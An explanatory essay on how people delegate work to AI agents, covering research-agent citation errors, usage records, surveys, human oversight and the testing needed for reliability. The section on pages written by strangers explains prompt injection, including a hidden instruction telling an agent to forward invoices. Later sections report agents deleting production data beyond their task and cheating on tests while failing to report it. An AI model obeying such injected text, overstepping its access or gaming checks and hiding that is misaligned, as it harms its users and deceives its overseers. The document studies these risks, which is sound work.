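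Shneiderman's argument is stronger when users don't yet know what they are looking for, because they learn by exploring and would miss that if an agent returned only an answer. When the question is clear and users would learn nothing from the search, as with Mitchell's email address, Maes's argument is stronger. Even then, users have to accept some loss of control. Maes said in 1995 that a task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want", according to a collection of quotations at Elon University.

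### From a question to a report with citations

Today's research agents take a question in ordinary language and return a written report with citations. For example, a British town council could ask one whether 20 mph speed limits have reduced injuries in towns of its size.

The agent first splits the question into parts. It needs a list of similar towns with such limits, the dates when the limits began, injury figures from before and after, and anything else that changed on the roads at the time. The model writes search queries for each part, and the harness runs them and returns the results. The agent then reads the most promising pages. Some contain leads instead of answers. If a local news story mentions that a council evaluated its own scheme, for example, the agent looks for the evaluation and takes the figures from there. When the model judges that it has enough information, it writes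 the report and gives a web address for each important claim.

Unlike the softbot, the research agent doesn't need descriptions of its sources, so it can use a small museum's website as easily as a stock-price service. The softbot could not have answered the council's question, because the answer is scattered through news stories and reports written for human readers.

However, a research agent has no equivalent of the softbot's complete list of Mitchells. If it has found six towns, it can't tell whether there is a seventh. It stops when the model decides the evidence is sufficient or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. Its report that no town has tried something may mean only that a few searches didn't find one.

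Some systems split a question among sub-agents. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared this with using a single agent. On one set of questions, a Claude model scored 0.88 by itself and 0.87 when it could use sub-agents, and GPT-5 scored 0.94 both ways. Of two other models, one did better with sub-agents and one did worse. The margins of error overlap for all four, so the sub-agents made no clear difference.

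### How often the citations fail

In April 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch, tested more than 200,000 links produced by language models and research agents. *Citation theatre*, an article about the study, reports that between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. The researchers concluded that these pages had probably never existed, though a few may have been real because the archive doesn't hold every page. Agents that cited more also made up more links, so a long list of references doesn't show that a report was carefully researched.

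A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) tested for this and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search engines and research agents. At these rates, a report with 40 citations would have two to seven dead links and eight to 24 citations that do not support the text. A simple program can find the dead links in seconds, but to find the unsupported claims, someone has to read the pages, which is the tedious work the user wanted to avoid.

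Venkit et al. also found that the research agents were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still gave one-sided answers to questions that people disagree about. One-sidedness is harder to notice than a bad citation, because every citation in a one-sided report can be accurate. To notice it, the council would have to already know about the missing evidence or search for it independently.

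Sometimes an agent invents facts as well. Researchers at the electronics company Oppo analyzed about 1,000 research reports, and nearly 20% of the errors they found were plausible inventions, according to The Decoder. One report gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such data isn't public. Another listed 24 references, all described as verified, but several of the links were dead.

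Overall scores for research agents need careful interpretation. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) automatically compares each report with a reference report and separately measures the number and accuracy of its citations. *DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from real requests to the research agent of Perplexity, a company that sells AI search, and grades the answers against criteria based on expert knowledge. Perplexity's agent came first in every subject area. Real requests are a good guide to what people want to know, but those from one company's customers may favor the product those customers chose.

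Developers have released stronger models since many of these tests, so current error rates may be lower. Even at the old rates, a user doesn't have to check every citation. If the council's decision depends on five of the 40, reading those five pages carefully removes much of the risk with an eighth of the effort.

### What users save

At the end of the 1997 debate, Shneiderman urged researchers to test their systems with real users doing real tasks. *From SERPs to Agents*, a paper from January 2026, describes a small test of that kind. Eight people did two complex tasks, such as planning a three-day trip, using ordinary AI search and an agent that works in several steps. With the agent, they took 245 seconds on average instead of 311 and asked 2.1 follow-up questions instead of 4.8. Their opening requests were 40% longer, so they specified more of the task at the start. The results are only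 suggestive, because the group was tiny and the statistical tests seem to include more observations than eight people could have supplied.

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) is more directly relevant to tedium. It compared AI assistants with Google Search for people researching a topic together. The assistants made the work less demanding and reduced the effort it took, but made no significant difference to how well participants thought they had done or how frustrated they were.

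*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. It compared two Perplexity products: Search, an assistant that looks things up and answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. Perplexity has a stake in the result, although researchers from Harvard Business School also took part, according to the company's announcement on beSpacific.

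People tend to give an agent harder tasks than they give an assistant, so a simple comparison of the two products would be misleading. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of almost identical opening requests that the same user had sent to both. They compared 10,000 such pairs, according to Jeremy Yang's blog post about the study. The study covers 27 February to 27 May 2026, the first three months after Computer's launch.

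| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Sessions in which the product paused to consult the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions in which the user stopped the product | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Estimated time to complete the task | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

Computer paused mostly to request approval, in 24% of sessions, and to ask open questions about what the user wanted, in 17%. Like the softbot, it sometimes had to interrupt its user to avoid doing the wrong thing.

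The time estimates, which imply a saving of 87%, are less reliable than the other figures because nobody timed the users. Yang and colleagues assumed that Search would find and summarize the information and that a person would do everything else by hand. They got the 269 minutes by estimating how long an experienced person would need for each of these other actions that Computer took. The 36 minutes match Computer's 26 minutes of work plus ten minutes that they assumed the user spends on oversight. Because machine time is cheap, the estimated cost falls by even more, 94%.

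Almost all of the saving therefore comes from work after the search, such as turning the information into a finished document. Both products gather information automatically. The study is good evidence that an agent saves time on whole tasks, but weak evidence that it finds information better than an assistant does.

The saving would remain even if the estimates were far off. According to Yang's blog post, Computer would still be cheaper on average even if the human times were 16 times too high. It would still be faster until the user's oversight took about 240 minutes instead of ten. Checking could take that long if a report had 40 citations and each took six minutes to verify. A careful user of Search would also have citations to verify, so counting this time only against Computer is not quite fair, but ten minutes is little time to verify the citations from either.

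Users were also dissatisfied with Computer 55% less often per request than with Search. The study judged this from the tone of the user's next message, so a user who hadn't noticed a false citation could count as satisfied. Some people may have turned to Computer because Search had just failed them, which would make Search look worse than it usually is. Yang adds that these early users were unusually comfortable with AI.

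Some of the benefit came from work that would otherwise not have happened. About 23% of requests to Computer included a kind of work that Yang and colleagues did not find in the same users' requests to Search. For these tasks, the right comparison is with *B*, the benefit of having the work done at all.

### Pages written by strangers

A research agent reads a great deal of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, and some of that text could give it a new goal. The softbot was in little danger of this because it stored any user name that netfind returned as a user name, whatever characters it contained. A false entry could send the memos to the wrong person, but it could not change the softbot's goal. Weld and Etzioni's proposed safety rules for softbots addressed a different danger, harmful side effects of the softbot's own plans.

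A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of web pages as text, so it has to work out from the wording and context which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, but it may still make mistakes. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which involves adding a sentence to a web page that looks like an instruction from the user. The sentence can be invisible to human visitors, for example if it is in white letters on a white background.

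If the agent can only read and write reports, the worst result is a bad report. If the council's agent can also read the council's email and send messages, an attacker could exploit that access. A page about speed limits might contain an instruction for AI assistants to forward recent invoices to a certain address. If the agent follows that instruction, the attacker gets the invoices without breaking into anything, because the agent already had permission to read and send them. Removing the agent's ability to send email would not fully solve the problem, because it could also leak information by opening a web page whose address contains the stolen text.

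The more pages an agent reads, the greater the risk. If one page in 10,000 contained such a trap, an agent that read 100 pages per report would encounter one in about 1% of its reports.

Maes chose tasks like recommending web pages because mistakes there do little harm. The same seems true of searching, unless the agent can also act. The possible harm *L* then depends on the most damaging thing it has permission to do, however trivial the question. The chance of an error, *p*, also becomes harder to estimate from experience. Attackers can try many wordings until one misleads the agent and then put it on thousands of pages, so an agent that has made no serious mistakes in a year may make many in a day.

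## What people hand over today: usage records and surveys

People delegate more to agents than programming and online research. Evidence of this wider use comes from the records of companies that sell agents and from surveys that ask workers what they have handed over. The company records are much larger than the surveys and don't rely on memory, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

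### Half of the actions are in software

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, the connection other companies use to build Claude into their own products. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the calls themselves, so Claude sorted them by field and estimated how risky each one was and whether a person was involved.

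Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few percent at most. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

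Counting tool calls gives extra weight to jobs that need many of them. Suppose a programming job takes 100 calls and answering a customer's complaint takes five. If each kind of work accounts for half of the calls, agents are answering 20 complaints for every programming job they do. Software work could therefore make up a much smaller share of delegated jobs than of calls.

The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers tested Claude's judgments, it was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on the most complex.

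The 0.8% rate is low for a single action, but agents take many actions. It averages one irreversible action in every 125 calls, although such actions are probably concentrated in a few kinds of work. Anthropic also can't always tell real actions from tests. It believes many of the calls that seemed to steal data were security exercises, and it doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered took place.

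### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own products, so its figures on autonomy come from Claude Code, its programming agent. The researchers measured how long Claude worked before finishing, asking a question or being stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

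The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent and bringing it bigger jobs, as well as benefiting from better models. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

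By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In Feng and colleagues' terms, many users seem to move from approver to observer and step in when they see a problem. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the product from the start, which could explain part of the difference.

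Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude stopped by itself more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Specifying the task (*S* in the cost model) therefore continues after the agent starts work.

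A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in that period. The share for writing documents and analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%, and the share for running software rose from 14% to 21%. These figures leave out jobs that run without a person at the keyboard, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's use.

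### From programmers to lawyers

Codex, OpenAI's agent, also began as a programming tool and spread to other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. The largest share of the work was still related to software. All six authors work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

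The study compares people with personal accounts, people at organizations that pay for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's own staff. It measures output in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a task, such as a team's rules for a monthly report.

| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex within four weeks | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
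| Share of ChatGPT and Codex output that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill within a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once within a week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

OpenAI's staff are far from typical, because they know the models well, can use them without limit and work for a company that wants them to. But their usage shows how quickly habits can change. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. At outside organizations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's output.

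Users also asked for bigger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of personal accounts. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who asked for at least an hour's work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

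These percentages count people, so they can rise just because each person makes more requests. Suppose one request in 200 is a full day's work. Someone who makes ten requests a month has about a 5% chance of making at least one that big, and someone who makes 60 has a 26% chance. The estimates also describe what people asked Codex to do, not necessarily what it managed to do. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts and included only people who let OpenAI train models on their data.

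### Coursework, shopping and email

Agents built for general use do a different mix of work. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in agent can click, fill in forms and send email. They classified every agent request that 100,000 randomly chosen users made between July and October 2025. A request counted only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another program, so plain web searches were excluded.

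Personal errands made up 55% of requests, professional work 30% and education 16%. Productivity and workflow was the largest topic (36%), followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Programming was not among the ten most common tasks, which included editing documents, comparing products and changing account settings.

The two largest topics add up to 57%, but the productivity topic includes chores such as unsubscribing from promotional emails and logging in to accounts. The 57% therefore can't show how much of the delegated work required serious thought. The label "cognitive work", which Digital Watch's *AI agents redefine knowledge work through cognitive collaboration* applied to more than half of the activity, is misleading.

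The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%. This share may be unusually high because the study period included the start of the university year and Perplexity had given students early access. Coursework also fits the cost model poorly, because the main benefit of an exercise is what the student learns by doing it, rather than the finished work. An agent that does the whole exercise saves the student time but removes most of that benefit, though an agent that explains a difficult step may increase it.

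Comet's early users were probably keener on technology than most people. Those who got access on the first day made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts, so the 30% for professional work covers only people who used a personal account for their job.

### What outsiders have measured

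Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity sell agents, and each chose what to count and publish. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that the later comparison between Perplexity's Search and Computer has four authors, three of whom work for the company. These commercial ties don't make the counts wrong, but outsiders can't repeat them because the data are private. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that research on usage has focused on American platforms, with little evidence about Chinese ones.

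A company also sees only what happens inside its product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had lacked a view of Claude's effects outside user sessions, and it introduced a survey to help fill the gap. Surveys by outsiders can also include people who don't use AI.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks in July 2026, using a panel recruited from a random sample of home addresses. According to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at least two percentage points either way.

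The share for any one task was much smaller, with the highest shares for analyzing data (7.1% of all respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). The question included tasks that a respondent's team used to hand over, so several colleagues could report the same change. The survey also covered AI in general, so some of these tasks may have gone to a chatbot that answers but takes no actions.

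Most people who used AI for a task still did much of it themselves. Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks that AI did in part, and on 53% of those it did mostly or entirely. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Respondents used 66% of AI's output with minor or no changes, which could mean that the output was good or that they didn't check it closely.

A much larger survey, of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that the benefits were very uneven (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*). Among those with jobs, 55% used AI for work less than once a month. Another 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and that group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The figures are self-reported and cover every kind of AI.

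### What people say they want to hand over

Usage records can't show which tasks people would delegate if they had a suitable agent. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), written before language-model agents were in use, Lubars and Tan studied what makes people willing to give a task to AI. They listed 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story, and collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each respondent rated one task for motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, then chose how much of it AI should do.

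Half of the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. The table gives the correlation between some of the ratings and the amount of work people wanted AI to do. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative correlation means that higher ratings went with less delegation.

| Rating | Doing the task oneself | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
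| I trust the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| I trust the AI to protect my interests and share my values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| The task needs creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| The task takes a lot of time or effort | no clear link | no clear link |
| The task needs training or expertise | no clear link | no clear link |
| I would enjoy the task or find it meaningful | no clear link | not asked |
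| Failure would do serious harm | no clear link | no clear link |

Effort, expertise and enjoyment correspond roughly to cost, demand and tedium, and none of them had a statistically reliable link with willingness to delegate. Motivation still seemed to matter in particular cases. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI does everything), respondents gave bedtime stories an average of 1.8 and scheduling a business meeting 3, although they considered the meeting riskier. On average, they did not prefer to leave everything to AI for any of the 100 tasks.

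Lubars and Tan had only about five responses per task in each version of the survey, and respondents often disagreed. The importance of trust is also partly obvious, since someone who thinks a machine can't do a job has no reason to hand it over, however dull or expensive the job is. In 2019 it was reasonable to think that about most of the tasks on the list, so the other reasons had little chance to make a difference.

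For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Stanford researchers Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do a task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The survey covered only computer tasks they knew from their own jobs, and the researchers had them think about enjoyment and job security before they answered.

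The average answer was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers there said they would accept help with organizing their work but not with creating it.

Workers with at least a moderate desire to have a task automated could choose several reasons. The most common, chosen by 69%, was to free up time for more valuable work. About 47% said the task was repetitive, the same share said automation could improve quality, and about 25% found the task stressful.

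Workers were less eager to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, which means enjoyment accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how the tasks ranked.

Shao and colleagues also compared these wishes with records of Claude's use from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use. Some of those occupations may employ few people, which would keep their share small however much each worker used Claude. The records also come from a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to what the same workers would now give an agent. Still, the low share suggests that a strong wish to delegate does not by itself lead to much delegation.

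### How far cost, demand and tedium explain the record

Agents are cheap, but they don't do a great deal of work in every kind of office. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on tasks chosen to represent 287 occupations that use computers. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper than the average worker. They also did worse work and sometimes made things up, so someone has to check the result. The cost of checking differs much more between occupations than the cost of running an agent does.

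Software is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic suggests this is one reason programming came first, as do Johnston and colleagues. Checking a contract or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. But the records can't prove that ease of checking is the decisive difference, because programmers also built the agents, heard about them first and already did all their work on computers.

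Hardly any of the tasks in these records require an agent in the way that handling a sudden fault on a distant spacecraft does. People can unsubscribe from emails themselves, for example. But agents do supply skills that their users lack. A lawyer with no training in programming can have Claude Code write a script that searches a folder of contracts for missing clauses. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user's goal was met and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else.

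The user's knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, people whom Claude rated as novices at the task had verified successes 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. A lawyer can have an agent write a script but still has to know which clauses a contract needs. In Perplexity's records, Yang and colleagues found that requests to Computer crossed the boundaries between occupations more often than requests to Search, which suggests that people also use agents to go beyond their own training.

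The tedium of a task explains whether people want to hand it to AI better than whether they actually do. In Epoch AI's survey, 25% of workers who maintain records used AI for that task, the lowest rate among the ten tasks. The highest rate was 57%, for designing computer systems and software, though most people would probably call record-keeping duller. AI use may be lower for record-keeping because ordinary software already does the easiest parts, or because employers don't want AI to handle confidential files. People who design software may also be delegating mainly the dull parts, which a survey of whole tasks would miss.

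None of these three reasons explains why people with similar jobs make different choices. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative survey of American workers and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use it. If the cost or dullness of a task determined whether people used AI for it, people who do the same task would mostly make the same choice.

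Part of the difference probably comes from employers. An agent can't do much for a legal department if it can't open the department's files, and an employee may be afraid to use one without permission. At OpenAI, the rapid change among legal and recruiting staff came during a company-wide effort that included training sessions, although the tools were also improving. An employer can also build an agent into a process so that individual workers no longer choose whether to use it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its API was automation, meaning Claude did the task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of use on its website.

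People also delegate work that they find interesting. Many programmers enjoy programming, yet it is the largest category in Anthropic's records. They seem to keep part of it for themselves. Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only about 20% of those about how to do it. Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey had similar preferences. In 47 of the 104 occupations, they most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

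## Why more responsibility calls for stronger assurance

So far, people have mostly given agents work that is small or easy to check. An agent that does this work well tends to get bigger jobs and access to more systems, so its mistakes can do more harm. People also stop watching each step, because watching uses up the time they hoped to save. An agent with more responsibility must therefore make fewer serious mistakes, and the people who depend on it need assurance, meaning evidence that it will behave safely. Without that evidence, an owner can't tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one and has no good reason to trust either with an important job.

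Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. The accompanying essay puts the worst losses at thousands of dollars and argues that they are this small only because the work people hand over is still small.

### Deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, the agent was working on the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes, but it used an access token (a digital key) that also worked on the real system.

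MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent did all of this with a single command to Railway, the company that stored the data. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and some of PocketOS's customers could hardly do business. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the data and fixed the outdated part of its system that had accepted the command.

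Two later cases rest on thinner evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. A program that empties a junction can therefore delete files elsewhere. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The release was weeks away, and the agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

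These cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the agents that had the same access and did no damage. But they do show that the damage can happen within 103 seconds, so a user who steps away to make coffee could miss all of it.

### How closely people watch

The argument's premise is that people supervise an agent less as it does more. There is an older reason to think they would supervise it badly even if they tried. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the people who run chemical plants and fly aircraft once machines do most of the work. Their remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But experiments on attention had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

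Forcing people to pay attention doesn't work well either. A plant can require its operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster than a person can and uses more information. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, human judgment is also a poor way to check it. Bainbridge concludes that the person "has been given an impossible task".

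Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

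The same problem affects reviewers of an agent's work. If an agent makes one serious error in 5,000 jobs and a reviewer checks ten jobs a day, the reviewer will see such an error about once every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. It is difficult to stay alert for that long. Still, a reviewer can read finished work slowly and reread it, which an operator watching a live process can't do. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies most strongly to people who watch agents while they act.

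Few people seem to supervise their agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised their programming agents. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long.

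The developers supervised the agent mostly before and after its work. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided big jobs into small ones. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with shortcuts. Several assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others accepted code because it passed its tests. Some also trusted agents more on subjects they didn't know themselves. One released a feature in a programming language that had been new to the developer a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

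Developers also took more care when the stakes were higher. One working on part of a larger system approved every line, while another building a demonstration was happy to let the agent "run wild". This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that people pay less attention as agents take on more. People may check important work more carefully, at least while there is little enough of it to read.

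Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to manage without watching. On longer tasks, developers would have more reason to watch, but they would also have more activity to follow. The study is consistent with Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually, although those users also interrupt the agent more often. Checking afterwards is enough for code that isn't yet in use, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the harmful action took effect at once.

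### How reliable an agent has to be

In the earlier example of an online shop, a programmer would fix a bug for $320. Delegating the job costs $149 before any harm from unnoticed errors, so the shop saves $171. If an unnoticed error happens with probability *p* and costs *L*, delegation pays only when

*p* × *L* < $171

If an error would cost $1,000,000, for example by exposing customers' card details, *p* must be below 0.000171, or about 1 in 5,800.

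Suppose the shop wants to establish this by testing. It runs the agent on *n* trial jobs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires this chance to be no more than 5%, so that an agent as bad as *p* would be unlikely to pass:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small

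Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the shop, the rule gives 3/0.000171, or about 17,500 trials.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Highest error rate at which delegation pays | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| $17,100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 580 | 1,750 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 5,800 | 17,500 |
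| $10,000,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 175,000 |

The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the possible loss. If the shop had one such job a day, 17,500 trials would take 48 years. A single error during the trials would raise the number needed to about 27,700.

The trials are also expensive. Because *p* counts errors that the normal 45-minute check misses, each trial needs a closer inspection. If that inspection costs $100, on top of $85 for the instructions, the agent and the normal check, the trials cost about $3.2 million in total. The shop would need 19,000 later jobs, each saving $171, to get its money back, even if the agent made no serious errors in them. A company that sells agents could spread the cost over thousands of customers, but trials on one shop's checkout page are weaker evidence about another's because their software is different.

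The closer inspection may miss errors too. If it finds only half of them, the shop needs twice as many trials, about 35,000. People who test agents face this problem. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

### When a good record stops counting

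The rule of three assumes that future jobs will resemble the trials. If the shop tested its agent in ordinary weeks, the 17,500 successes would be poor evidence about the week of its biggest sale, or about jobs after the shop changes its payment provider. Longer jobs may also differ from short ones. One developer in the Microsoft study said that after 30 minutes or an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

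The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same. But Gordon (2000) explains in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* that designers can't foresee every situation, so a useful agent should be able to change its plans as it learns. Learning makes its behavior harder to predict, and even a simple learning method can change that behavior a lot. Strictly speaking, an agent that changes after every job would need new trials after each one.

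Most language models don't change while people use them, but the agents built on them do. An agent may keep notes from earlier jobs, a user may edit its standing instructions, and the developer may replace the model. Two versions can behave very differently. In a recent set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The newer version was better here, but trials of the old one couldn't have shown that.

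### How often agents cheat

Those rates come from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent does something that passes a check without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

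Cheating matters more than its frequency suggests. Honest mistakes are not especially likely to pass a check, but cheating produces results that pass it, so it adds directly to *p*, the chance of an unnoticed error.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
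| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over only 25 scenarios, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

The best cheating rate, 0.8%, is about 47 times the shop's limit of one $1,000,000 loss in 5,800 jobs, but most cheats wouldn't cause a loss that large, and a good reviewer would catch some of them. Suppose one cheat in 100 escapes review and causes such a loss. GPT-6.2 Astra would then cause one such loss in 12,500 jobs, within the shop's limit, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cause one in about 160. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the shop would need to know the real one before relying on either model.

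It's also uncertain whether an agent that cheats on small tasks will cheat on important ones. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a report that treats cheating on small tasks as a warning of cheating on important ones. Some evidence supports this view. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

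### How a local failure spreads

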